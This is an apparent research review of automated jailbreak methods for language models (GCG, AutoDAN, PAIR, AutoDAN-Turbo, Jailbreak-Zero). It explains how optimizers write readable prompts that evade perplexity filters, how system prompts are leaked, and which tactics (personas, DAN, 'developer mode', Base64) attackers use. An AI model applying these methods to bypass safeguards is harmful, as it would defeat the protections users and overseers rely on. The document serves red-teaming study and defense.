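# What readable optimized jailbreak prompts reveal about language model vulnerabilities

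## What is an optimized jailbreak prompt, and what makes one readable?

A jailbreak prompt is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Users began writing such prompts by hand and trading them online soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In 2023 researchers began to find them automatically, using programs that try out variations on a text, score each one against a measurable objective and keep the best. A prompt found this way is called an optimized prompt, and it may contain no human-written text.

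The best-known search method of 2023 generated unreadable strings of word fragments and symbols. Other methods, which had to produce readable text, came up with fictional settings and unusual output formats, tactics that Reddit users already knew well.

### Safety training and refusal

A large language model predicts text by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability that depends on the text so far. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of writing. They then fine-tune it to follow instructions and, in safety training, to refuse certain kinds of request. People or another AI system typically compare candidate replies, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This training does not reliably remove what the model picked up in pretraining, so a jailbreak can still bring it out.

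*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the definition that much later work follows. A jailbreak attack takes a prompt that asks for something the model was trained to avoid, and submits a modified version to try to get an on-topic reply to the original. The attacker in the paper can only type into a chat window, and cannot see the model's weights or change the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation.

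### Tactics people found by hand

Early knowledge of jailbreaks came largely from collections of what users had posted. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, sorted one of the first into three types and ten patterns. Their 78 prompts came from Jailbreak Chat, a sharing site, according to the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023). A later study, *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), covers 448 prompts from forums, GitHub, Reddit and Discord. The tactics that matter most for what follows are these:

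- Some prompts ask the model to play a character who has no rules. The famous one is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which Wei and colleagues credit to a Reddit post of 2022. The name became the title of a larger study of prompts from the wild, by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Do Anything Now*.
- Others wrap the request in a story, an imaginary scenario or a supposed research project. The context changes and the thing requested stays the same.
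- Instruction overriding tells the model that its earlier rules no longer hold, or claims a special mode with higher privileges. "Developer mode" is one version. Another borrows "sudo", the command that lends a computer user administrator rights.
- Changes of format and language ask for the reply as an encyclopedia article, a block of structured data or the output of a program, or put the request itself into a foreign language or a cipher.

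Liu and colleagues found that some form of pretending was the most common type of jailbreak. Of the 78 prompts, only 5 (6.41%) tried to shift the model's attention to a different task and 14 (17.96%) claimed higher privileges, and many of these also used pretending. Their explanation is that pretending needs only a change of context, while the other two types require more elaborate logic and sometimes some knowledge of computer science.

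The vocabulary for describing these tactics has lasted. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue from October 2026, regroups the 2023 patterns under its own headings and still includes personas, research pretexts and prompts structured like programs. A tactic's inclusion in a catalogue is not evidence that it still works on current models.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods in April and May 2023 on 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety evaluations. Without any attack, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none. With a popular persona prompt, GPT-4 answered 75% and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 97%. That prompt and every other pure role-play attack never worked on Claude, apparently because Anthropic had trained it specifically against harmful role-play. The training was too broad, since Claude also refused a harmless control question under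 the role-play prompts. Other methods still worked on Claude, with at least one succeeding for each of the 32 requests.

### Two proposed causes

Why should such simple tricks get past training that cost so much effort? Wei and colleagues proposed two causes.

They call one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. Suppose a bookshop trains its chatbot to follow customers' instructions exactly and never to reveal an ending. A customer asks for a summary of a ten-chapter detective novel, with one sentence for each chapter. The chatbot can't summarize the last chapter without revealing the ending, and leaving it out would disobey the customer. A jailbreak of this kind increases the pressure to follow instructions until the model is more likely to comply than refuse.

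Mismatched generalization occurs when a model has abilities that its safety training didn't cover. This happens because pretraining uses far more varied text than safety training does. Suppose the bookshop used only English examples to train its chatbot not to reveal the murderer's name, but the underlying model also reads Portuguese. A customer who asks in Portuguese may get the name.

Wei and colleagues had evidence for both. To test competing objectives, they told GPT-4 to begin its reply with a compliant-sounding phrase. It answered 22% of the harmful requests, but only 6% when they replaced the phrase with a plain greeting. With a second prompt, which ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, it answered 25%, and none when they reversed the prompt's rules. The effect therefore depended on the content of the instructions, not just on the extra text.

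To test mismatched generalization, Wei and colleagues used Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests encoded this way. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear because it mostly could not read the encoding. The more capable model was more vulnerable, which fits the idea that its abilities outran its safety training. The researchers concluded that bigger models would not fix the problem by themselves.

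This evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge, because GPT-4 and Claude are closed models and nobody outside could check what their safety training had covered. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and describes the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. Some jailbreaks also fit both causes. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies pretexts such as "for research" under competing objectives, since they appeal to helpfulness. But a strange enough pretext is also a situation that safety training may never have included, so it fits the other cause equally well. The two causes are most useful as questions to ask about any jailbreak.

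### What the optimizer is asked to do

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is the method that made automated jailbreaks practical. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the harmful request as it was and searched for an adversarial suffix, a text to add after it. Their objective concerns only the first few words of the reply:

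$$\min_{s}\; -\log p(t \mid r, s)$$

Here $r$ is the request, $s$ is the suffix and $t$ is a short opening in which the model agrees and restates the request. $p(t \mid r, s)$ is the probability that the model begins its reply with $t$ after reading $r$ and $s$. Machine learning conventionally minimizes a quantity, so the search minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, which is equivalent to maximizing the probability. The search swaps tokens in the suffix one at a time. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible swap would help and shortlists candidates from those estimates. It then tests a sample from the shortlist and keeps the best.

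The objective scores only the opening of a reply. A full target answer would be too specific, since many different replies would count as compliance and each request would need its own target. Zou and colleagues reasoned that if agreement is the most likely start, the rest of the answer tends to follow. They had the opening restate the request because otherwise a suffix that changed the subject and asked for a joke would satisfy the objective with an agreeable first word.

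Wei and colleagues had found this same weakness by hand with their compliant-sounding phrase, and the optimizer exploits it much more effectively. When Zou and colleagues simply told the model to start with an agreeing phrase, the share of answered requests rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4. They ran GCG on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Out of 100 harmful requests, attacked one at a time, GCG succeeded on 99 with Vicuna-7B, a model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, and on 56 with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

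The suffix appears in the formula only as text the model has read before replying. No term scores it for grammar, sense or resemblance to anything a person would write, so two suffixes that make agreement equally likely are equally good, even if one is a polite sentence and the other is gibberish. Gibberish is also far more plentiful, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives about $6 \times 10^{44}$ strings of ten tokens, and only a tiny fraction of them are English. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) also attributes the lack of concrete meaning in GCG's suffixes to the loss having no constraint on fluency. Gibberish suffixes are therefore evidence about the objective, and do not by themselves show that models are especially open to gibberish.

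### Measuring readability

Perplexity is the usual stand-in for readability. It measures how improbable a language model finds a text, averaged over the tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

The perplexity of a text with $N$ tokens is one divided by the $N$th root of the product of the tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model partway through a recipe gives "salt" a probability of 1/16, then "and" 1/2, then "pepper" 1/2. The product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Replacing only "pepper" with a stray fragment to which the model gives a probability of 1/16,000 lowers the product to 1/512,000 and the cube root to 1/80, so the perplexity rises to 80.

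GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured their perplexity in *AutoDAN* using Vicuna-13B. GCG suffixes optimized on Vicuna-7B had a perplexity of 287,884, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary user prompts. Suffixes from the AutoDAN method, which searches for compliance and readability together, had a perplexity of 12. That is lower than for user prompts, presumably because people's prompts contain typos, code and abrupt turns.

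Gaps of that size make detection easy. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that rejects any prompt above a perplexity threshold. It caught every GCG prompt but let through all the plain harmful requests from the same benchmark, because it detects strange text and those requests were in ordinary English.

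Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of meaning and readability. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) uses the older model GPT-2 to score "This film is good" at 136.60 and "This film is bad", which means the opposite, at 237.38. The misspelled "This film is goodd" scores 1044.97, though any reader understands it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics also tend to score high, so a strict filter will stop innocent users. Scores from different models are not comparable either, because each model assigns its own probabilities to text. A readable prompt therefore has to have low perplexity and also read as ordinary language to a person.

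### Counting successes

Nearly every claim about jailbreaks relies on an attack success rate, the share of tested requests that a judge counts as answered instead of refused. This rate can change with the choice of requests, the judge, and what counts as an answer.

A jailbreak's success rate means very little without a no-attack baseline, because it also depends on the requests and the number of attempts. *All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) used questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited and counted a success if any of 25 attempts got a direct answer. With no attack, the success rate was 34.4% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, and the models answered questions in some categories, such as political lobbying, almost every time. Handwritten jailbreak prompts reached only 35.4% on GPT-4, which is lower than the rate for asking directly.

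Then there is the judge. Wei and colleagues labelled more than 5,500 replies by hand as refused, complied or unclear, and did not score whether the content was accurate. Handwork of that kind is slow, so many studies use phrase matching: a reply counts as a success unless it opens with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry". Zhu and colleagues checked this shortcut against two human labellers on 600 replies, 200 from each of three models. They also tried GPT-4 as a judge, with detailed instructions and a worked example. The success rates, in percent, came out like this:

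| Model that replied | Phrase matching | GPT-4 as judge | Human labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 97.0 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.0 | 58.0 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4 | 23.5 | 14.5 | 10.5 |

Zhu and colleagues report that phrase matching overstates the success rate by 9 to 15 percent, depending on the model. Those figures are percentage points, and they match the gap between phrase matching and the GPT-4 judge. The gap between phrase matching and the human labels is wider, at 11 to 16 points. On GPT-4, phrase matching gave more than double the true rate. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because a more capable model often starts by going along with the request and then steers into something harmless, so its reply contains no stock refusal for the matcher to find.

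A poor automated judge can make an even larger error by undercounting. An off-the-shelf classifier for harmful text put Vicuna's rate at 5.5%, while people put it at 85.8%. People were also unsure about 48 of the 600 replies. It can be hard to decide, for example, whether a model has complied if it responds to a request for a mind-reading machine with a vague sketch of a helmet.

Zhu and colleagues still judged phrase matching good enough for most of their experiments. That is defensible for comparing two prompts on one model, where the error may be roughly the same for both. It is less defensible for comparing models, because the error changes with the model, and any claim about transfer depends on such comparisons.

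## What does an optimizer write when its jailbreak must read as normal text?

The evidence that automated search rediscovers human jailbreak tactics comes largely from one 2023 experiment. Zhu and colleagues ran AutoDAN, the method whose suffixes had a perplexity of 12, on the open model Vicuna-7B. Some of the resulting prompts used fictional settings, foreign languages or odd output formats. The search had no example jailbreaks to imitate, and its score had no term for any of these tactics.

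Two different methods share the name AutoDAN. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe the other one in *AutoDAN: Generating Stealthy Jailbreak Prompts on Aligned Large Language Models*. Their search begins with a jailbreak prompt that a person wrote. A language model rewrites it in many ways, and a genetic algorithm, a search procedure loosely modelled on evolution, keeps the versions most likely to get a compliant reply and recombines their sentences and words. Liu, Xu and colleagues keep the new prompts close to the original because it has already worked, so any role-play in the final prompt probably came from the original.

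Zhu and colleagues start with an empty suffix, so their method can test whether the tactics appear without a human example. They acknowledge that methods like the other AutoDAN can often jailbreak Llama-2 with readable text, which theirs struggles to do.

### Choosing one token at a time

Zhu and colleagues added a readability penalty to GCG and tested it on Vicuna-7B. The penalty lowered the perplexity of the suffixes to 1,143, still about nine times the median for ordinary user prompts. GCG starts with a fixed number of tokens and changes them in any order. Changing an early word in a sentence can alter the meaning of everything after it, so a swap that improves the beginning often spoils the rest.

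AutoDAN writes the suffix from left to right, as a language model writes its replies. It chooses a token, fixes it and moves on to the next. A new token therefore has to fit only the text before it, which the search will never change again. Each candidate gets a score with two parts:

$$\text{score}(x)=\log p(x\mid r,s)+w\,\log p(t\mid r,s,x)$$

Here $r$ is the request and $t$ is the compliant opening, as in GCG's objective, but $s$ is now the part of the suffix already in place, and $x$ is the candidate for the next token. The first term, the text score, is high when $x$ is a likely continuation in ordinary writing. The second term, the attack score, is high when adding $x$ makes the model likely to begin its reply with $t$. The weight $w$ sets how much the attack score counts.

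One run of the model gives the text score for every token in the vocabulary, but the exact attack score takes a separate run for each candidate. To save time, AutoDAN first shortlists tokens by using gradients to estimate the attack score, as GCG does. It then computes exact scores for the shortlist only and picks a token at random, favouring those with high scores, so repeating the attack gives different prompts.

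The optimizer has to use both the attack score and the text score from the start, when it shortlists tokens. When Zhu and colleagues left the text score out of the shortlisting step, the perplexity of the prompts rose above 100 because the shortlist contained few readable tokens. When they left the attack score out of either the shortlisting or the final selection, the success rate fell almost to zero.

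### Where the attack score changes the text

The attack score's influence at each point in the text depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is high after "a story set in a", where hundreds of nouns would fit, and low after "once upon a", where nearly everyone writes "time".

The table below gives invented scores for three candidates in each of two places. Only the differences between candidates affect the choice, so the table shows attack scores as bonuses over the candidate that helps the attack least. The bonuses are the same in both places.

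| Text so far | Candidate | Text score | Attack bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a story set in a" | castle | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| "a story set in a" | village | −2.2 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| "a story set in a" | school | −2.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| "once upon a" | time | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| "once upon a" | hill | −6 | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| "once upon a" | Tuesday | −7 | 0.5 | −6.5 |

The bonuses change the winner only after "a story set in a", where "village" overtakes "castle". If AutoDAN draws from just these three words, with odds that follow the totals, the chance of "village" rises from 34% to 65%, while the chance of "time" falls only from 99.6% to 98.7%. A bonus of 1.5 multiplies a word's odds against a rival with no bonus by about 4.5. That can change the most likely word when the candidates start out about equally likely, but it has little effect when one is already almost 400 times as likely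 as another.

Zhu and colleagues show the same effect with real scores. Adding the attack score pushed four of the five leading candidates out of the top five at a position with many readable options, but only one at a position with few.

The attack score therefore mainly influences choices that normal text leaves open, such as where to set a story, which language to reply in or what format to use. It rarely affects grammar or word endings. Any recognizable trace it leaves in the finished prompt should be in the content, so it is reasonable to look for tactics there.

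AutoDAN's suffixes for Vicuna-7B passed for normal text under a perplexity filter. Zhu and colleagues set the filter to flag 10% of more than 20,000 real user prompts. They optimized each suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 25 others. Without the filter, GCG succeeded on 96.4% of the new requests, GCG with the readability penalty on 86.9% and AutoDAN on 88.0%. With the filter, the figures were 0%, 21.1% and 88.0%. To hold AutoDAN below 60%, the filter would have had to flag more than 90% of the real prompts. These rates come from phrase matching, which overstated success on Vicuna by about 11 points compared with human labels, but that error is much smaller than the gap between AutoDAN and the other two methods with the filter on.

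Llama-2-7B-Chat was much harder to jailbreak. With the heaviest attack weight that Zhu and colleagues tried on it, AutoDAN succeeded about 31% of the time on the request it was optimizing for, and the suffixes had an average perplexity of 769. With the lightest weight, perplexity fell to 197 and success to 8%. The very smooth prompts came from a model that was easy to jailbreak, and attacking a more resistant model required somewhat less readable prompts.

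### The tactics that appeared

Zhu and colleagues sort their Vicuna-7B examples into two groups and link each to one of the causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues proposed.

Zhu and colleagues call one group of prompts "shifting domains". These prompts ask for the reply in an unusual setting, such as an imaginary world, a foreign language or program code. Zhu and colleagues attribute the prompts' success to mismatched generalization, since safety training is unlikely to have covered such settings.

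The prompts in the other group, "detailizing instructions", specify details of the reply, such as a particular format, quotations from a book that may not exist, or several styles at once. Zhu and colleagues point to competing objectives as the reason these prompts work, because each added detail gives the model another instruction to follow.

Both explanations are plausible, but Zhu and colleagues tested neither. Vicuna was probably familiar with these settings, since the ChatGPT conversations it was trained on presumably contain plenty of fiction, code and languages other than English. Mismatched generalization depends on whether the model had seen refusals in those settings, which the experiment doesn't address.

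### How solid is the rediscovery?

The two groups are based on five prompts, one for each tactic, which Zhu and colleagues shorten in the main text and give in full in the appendix. They do not explain how they chose the five, and they write only that "some" prompts use each approach. For a separate test, they generated 20 suffixes on Vicuna-7B and kept the ten with the best scores. They could have counted how often each tactic appeared in these, but they published no count, so it is unclear whether a tactic such as using a fictional setting is common or rare in AutoDAN prompts.

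The full versions are messier than their labels:

| Group | Label | What the full example contains |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting domains | Role-play | An imaginary city as the setting, with no character to play, then a reminder that the platform forbids illegal content |
| Shifting domains | Foreign language | An instruction to use one foreign language only |
| Shifting domains | Code | A reference to a programming feature, then a textbook-style explanation of it |
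| Detailed instructions | Output format | An instruction to use an earlier answer as the template for a story |
| Detailed instructions | Quotations | A fictional setting, a reference to a business book and a disclaimer |

Three of the five involve fiction, and two of those are in the group that is supposed to work through detailed instructions. Another reader could easily have sorted them differently and so linked them to a different cause. The role-play example is odder still, because the reminder about illegal content is followed by a reply that accepts it and asks for a more harmless setting. These sentences would hardly help an attacker. They look like text Vicuna would produce when continuing a chat, which suggests that the text score accounts for much of what the optimizer writes.

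Zhu and colleagues did the sorting themselves and report no check on the tactics like the double labelling they used for replies. The scheme wasn't designed to fit these prompts, since Wei and colleagues published it before AutoDAN existed, but it is so broad that it would fit almost anything. A fluent writer extending a harmless request, such as one for instructions on pruning a rose bush, might add "in a small city garden" to change the setting, "using only hand tools" to restrict the method, or "in three short steps" to fix the format. Text that follows a request usually does one of these things, because there are few other ways to extend it.

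That leaves open whether text optimized only for fluency would show similar themes. Zhu and colleagues generated such suffixes when they switched off the attack score to measure its contribution, but they reported only the suffixes' success rates and perplexity, not their themes. Someone who doesn't know which suffixes came from which setting could easily make the comparison by counting the tactics in both sets.

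The experiments contain some indirect evidence, but it is mixed. When AutoDAN wrote text to go before the request instead of after it, all three printed examples were about languages, tables or the style of the answer, and none had a fictional setting. The position of the text seems to affect its theme, as we would expect if the theme came from ordinary fluency.

However, the success rate is near zero without the attack score, so fluent text alone doesn't jailbreak Vicuna, and the attack score must be selecting for something besides fluency. That may include words about format. GCG's objective doesn't reward meaningful text, yet all three GCG suffixes in the same appendix contain stray words such as "tutorial", "manual", "bullet" or "summary", so the attack objective may favour such words by itself. A mundane explanation could be that the compliant opening introduces the requested content,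 and a word like "tutorial" makes such an opening more natural whether or not the model has had any safety training.

The examples lack two of the best-known human tactics. No example tells the model that its earlier rules no longer apply (instruction overriding), and none creates a character without rules, although the method's name stands for "Automatically Do-Anything-Now". A persona appears only in a variant called Semi-AutoDAN, in which the researchers wrote the opening and closing lines, cast the model as a historical figure, and let the search fill in the middle. The text the search produced was in keeping with that role.

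AutoDAN may miss tactics such as personas partly because it writes from left to right. It chooses each token for its immediate gain and cannot go back to change it. A persona prompt often needs several sentences of setup before it has any effect, so its early tokens would gain little, while naming a place or a format can help within a few words. If this is right, the missing tactics reflect the search procedure more than the model, and a different search might find them.

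AutoDAN's prompts are also "from scratch" only in the sense that the search didn't start from a human jailbreak. The language model that scores the text learned from human writing. The ChatGPT conversations used to train Vicuna may even include some jailbreak attempts, since users were sharing them at the time. AutoDAN could therefore be steering the model toward tactics from its training data rather than inventing new ones.

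The abstract of the version that Zhu and colleagues published at the COLM conference in August 2024 still describes "emerging strategies commonly seen in manual jailbreak attacks". The 2023 examples show that a search without a human example can reach prompts that use fiction, code, a foreign language or detailed formatting. They give little evidence of how often this happens, or whether the recognizable tactic is what makes a prompt work. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the result might support Thilo Hagendorff's claim that deceptive abilities have emerged in language models. That is a stretch, because the search raises the probability of a particular opening to the model's reply, and a fictional setting can do this without any attempt to deceive.

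### A second goal: leaking the system prompt

The attack half of the score can be used to elicit outputs other than harmful content. Zhu and colleagues adapted it to make a model reveal its system prompt, which a company may want to keep private.

The AutoDAN experiment on prompt leaking used system prompts from a public collection, with roles such as translator or computer terminal, and added an order not to share them with anyone. It used 25 of these prompts for optimization and 25 others for testing. There was no harmful request to attach a suffix to, so AutoDAN wrote the entire user message, optimizing it to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to give its previous instructions. A leak counted as successful if the reply scored above 0.7 on ROUGE, a standard measure of text overlap with a maximum of 1.

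On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN succeeded 95.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a plain one-sentence request for the system prompt. On the larger Vicuna-13B, the figures were 77.8% and 2.0%. The same two-part search therefore works for a second goal, and on new system prompts as well as those it was optimized on. But the plain request is a weak baseline. People had been extracting system prompts by hand for some time, and a comparison with their best attempts would have been more informative.

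Of the three leaking prompts in the appendix, two read like stray notes to a copy-editor. The third is a short, polite request to repeat what came before, which means almost the same as the plain request that nearly always failed. Zhu and colleagues report a success rate for the method, not for each prompt, so this one may have done worse than average. If it did nearly as well, its wording would have to account for most of the gap between 2.0% and 95.6%, since it contains no tactic that a person would recognize.

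## Do other automated attackers arrive at the same tactics?

Since 2023, several research groups have built automated attackers, and many of the resulting prompts use tactics that people already knew. How far this supports the AutoDAN result of Zhu and colleagues depends on what each attacker started with. Starting points range from a complete human jailbreak to an empty prompt with no instructions. Only attackers that start with little or nothing can offer evidence of rediscovery, because a program that receives a role-play prompt and returns a better one has not rediscovered role-play.

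### Attackers that start from human jailbreaks

Liu, Xu and colleagues' genetic search, also named AutoDAN, starts with the most human knowledge, a complete handwritten jailbreak of the "Do Anything Now" type. At the word level, the search scores each word based on the prompts that contain it, then replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with high-scoring words. This can improve a persona prompt but is unlikely to turn it into a different tactic.

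Other searches can change a human starting text much more. *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes one that inserts, deletes and swaps tokens anywhere in a prompt. One run against Llama-2-7B started from a handwritten prompt about a character who breaks every rule. The optimized version kept the character's name and scraps of the rule-breaking text but became a muddled story about office charts and an email. As with the AutoDAN examples, the label is open to dispute because the result could be classed as a persona, a fictional setting or a writing task.

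Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, gave their attacker, a language model, a set of tactics instead of a finished prompt. In their method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the attacker writes a prompt for a target model, and a judge scores whether the reply counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker receives its prompt, the reply and the score, and tries again. They ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for each request, with up to three attempts in each.

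The attacker's instructions came in three versions, one recommending role-playing, one appeals to logic and one endorsement by an authority. Each included example prompts and explanations of why they might work. With the open model Mixtral as the attacker, PAIR succeeded on 88 of 100 requests to Vicuna-13B, and the role-playing version produced 82 of those successes. PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4 and 4% to Llama-2.

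The figure of 82 out of 88 shows that role-playing was the most effective of three tactics against Vicuna. It doesn't show whether the attacker would have found role-playing on its own, because Chao and colleagues had told it to use that tactic.

Chao and colleagues also ran the attack without the human examples. Success on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%, and they noticed that the prompts were more direct and tended to "lack creativity", so some of the attacker's inventiveness evidently came from the examples. (The pair of models that scored 93% here scored 88% in the main experiment, so the results vary by a few points between runs.)

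PAIR's jailbreaks were also most likely to appear on the first or second attempt in a conversation, and longer conversations brought diminishing returns. This suggests that the attacker mostly used tactics it already had from its instructions or training. If it were working out a tactic from the target's replies, we would expect more of the successes to come later.

### Attackers that choose their own tactics

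*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) removed the list of tactics. The system starts with an empty library and asks the attacker model to use any strategy it can imagine. Another model scores each reply. A summarizing model then compares two logged attempts with different scores, and writes a name and a definition for whatever the higher-scoring prompt did differently. Its prompt includes the names already in the library and instructions not to duplicate them. In later attempts, the attacker receives strategies that previously raised the score after a similar reply.

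This worked well against the models of the time. On 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, the version with Llama-3-70B as the attacker succeeded on 88.5% against GPT-4 Turbo. It averaged 57.7% across eight target models, compared with 33.1% for the runner-up, Rainbow Teaming, which uses eight strategies that its designers specified. A high success rate therefore did not require a human-written list of tactics.

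The library held 21 strategies when Llama-2-7B was the attacker, 56 with Llama-3-70B and 73 with Gemma-7B. Liu, Li and colleagues illustrate their method with a strategy that combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users. The combination may be new to jailbreaking, but endorsement by an authority is one of the three tactics that Chao and colleagues gave their attacker, and advertisers have long paired experts with satisfied customers.

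The size of a library is weak evidence of how wide a range of tactics it contains. In the main experiments, the same model served as attacker and summarizer, so it named its own tactics. Two prompts with different scores can also differ in many ways, so the summarizer's choice of which difference mattered is a guess. Gemma-7B produced a longer list than the much larger Llama-3-70B but had a slightly lower average success rate, 56.4% against 57.7%. It may have split similar ideas into more entries.

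A test of whether strategies carry over gives a better clue to where they come from. Liu, Li and colleagues let the library of 21 strategies grow while seven attacker models each attacked seven targets. With Llama-2-7B as the attacker, the library stayed at 21 for every target. With each of the other six attackers, it grew to between 23 and 35 for every target. In these tests, whether the library grew depended only on the attacker. This fits the idea that an attacker draws on tactics it already has, though Llama-2-7B may also have been too weak to find more.

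Liu, Li and colleagues then added seven strategies from academic papers, including ciphers and pictures made of text characters. With Llama-3-70B as the attacker, success on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 88.5% to 93.4%, which suggests that the attacker's own 56 strategies lacked something useful. With Gemma-7B as the attacker, the reported rise is from 73.8% to 81.9%. But the main results give 83.8% for the same pair of models without human strategies, so it is unclear whether adding them helped.

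Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, removed the feedback as well. Their attacker, Gemma 3 27B, is given a description of an unwanted behaviour but no tactics, and writes 1,000 prompts for it in a single step. Two small open models stand in for the real target, and a judge scores their replies. The 30 best prompts then go to the real target, and the attack counts as a success if any of them works. On 200 HarmBench behaviours, Hu and colleagues report success rates of 99.5% on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Allowing 30 attempts raises these rates, but they are still very high for an attacker that was given no tactics.

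The results give much less evidence about which tactics the attacker used. Hu and colleagues measure diversity by counting the distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts for each of 14 safety policies, and the basic attacker averaged about 196. Two prompts that put different subjects into the same fictional frame would probably count as two topics, so this score can't show how many tactics an attacker used.

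Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned the attacker on its own successful attacks. Its average success rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 21.1% to 56.2%, while the number of topics fell slightly, to 182. When they removed near-duplicates from a larger set of successful attacks before training, the number of topics rose to 346 and the success rate was 52.5%.

The basic version of Jailbreak-Zero does not learn from any target while it writes. The stand-in models only select among finished prompts, so every tactic must come from the attacker's training or from chance. The high success rates show that a modern language model can already write jailbreaks, but not that it could devise a tactic absent from its training.

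### How many tactics does a trained attacker use?

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts the tactics its attacker model uses. The attacker rewrites a plain request so that another model, the defender, will go along with it. Its instructions describe this goal but list no tactics. Reinforcement learning, which trains the attacker by reward, then makes successful rewrites more likely.

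Researchers compared two ways of training an attacker. In one, the attacker trained against a defender that never changed. In the other, called Self-RedTeam, a single model played both attacker and defender, so the defender kept learning to resist whatever the attacker was doing.

Late in training, Liu, Jiang and colleagues sampled about 250 prompts from each attacker. They gave GPT-4o the original request, the rewritten version and a list of 35 tactics, and asked it to choose the one that best described the change. The list came from WildTeaming, a project that mined tactics from real users' conversations with chatbots. The shares, in percent, were as follows:

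| Tactic | Attacker trained alone | Attacker trained against a learning defender |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the request in a detailed context | 86.3 | 27.6 |
| Playing the request down with nuanced wording | in "other" | 29.8 |
| Implying the harm without stating it | 4.0 | 24.4 |
| Giving the request a moral purpose | in "other" | 10.7 |
| Coded language or pseudonyms | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Other | 6.1 | 0.8 |

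They summarized each distribution by its entropy, taken here over tactics instead of next tokens:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

In this formula, $p_i$ is the share of prompts that use tactic $i$. The number of effective tactics, $2^H$, is the number of equally common tactics that would give the same entropy. For example, an attacker that used four tactics equally often would have an entropy of 2 bits and $2^2=4$ effective tactics. The attacker trained alone had an entropy of 0.90 bits, or $2^{0.90}\approx1.9$ effective tactics. The attacker trained against a learning defender had 2.20 bits, or $2^{2.20}\approx4.6$.

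The attacker trained alone regularly used only one tactic, though the figure of 1.9 could suggest two. That tactic accounts for 214 of its 248 prompts but only 0.18 bits of the entropy, while the other 34 prompts contribute 0.72 bits. Two prompts drawn at random from this attacker would share a tactic about 75% of the time, compared with about 24% for the other attacker.

The sample mixes harmful and benign requests because the attacker also practised making harmless requests look suspicious. For benign requests alone, the entropies were 1.71 and 2.29 bits, or about 3.3 and 4.9 effective tactics. The collapse must therefore have been even sharper on the harmful requests, which are the ones that matter for jailbreaks.

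The attacker collapses onto one tactic because the reward gives no credit for a second tactic when the first already beats the defender, and a fixed defender stays vulnerable to the first. A defender that learns makes each tactic less rewarding over time, which pushes the attacker toward others. The tactics an optimizer finds are therefore a guide to what earns the most reward against one defender under one reward function. The target may also be vulnerable to tactics the optimizer did not find.

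Part of the collapse may be in the subject of the prompts rather than in their tactics. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that the attacker trained alone kept turning quite different requests into variations on a disinformation campaign, and increasingly failed to preserve the original intent. In some of the prompts that GPT-4o classed as "putting the request in a detailed context", the attacker may have just changed the subject.

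Still, the winning tactic, putting a request in a new context, is close to the pretending that Liu, Deng and colleagues found most often in the handwritten prompts of early 2023. But the attacker trained against a learning defender almost never used personas. WildTeaming's list of tactics includes role-play as an evil bot, but five other tactics cover 99.2% of that attacker's prompts. In PAIR, role-play found nearly all the jailbreaks. The instructions probably explain much of the difference, since Chao and colleagues told an attacker to role-play, while Liu, Jiang and colleagues told theirs to revise a given request and stay on topic.

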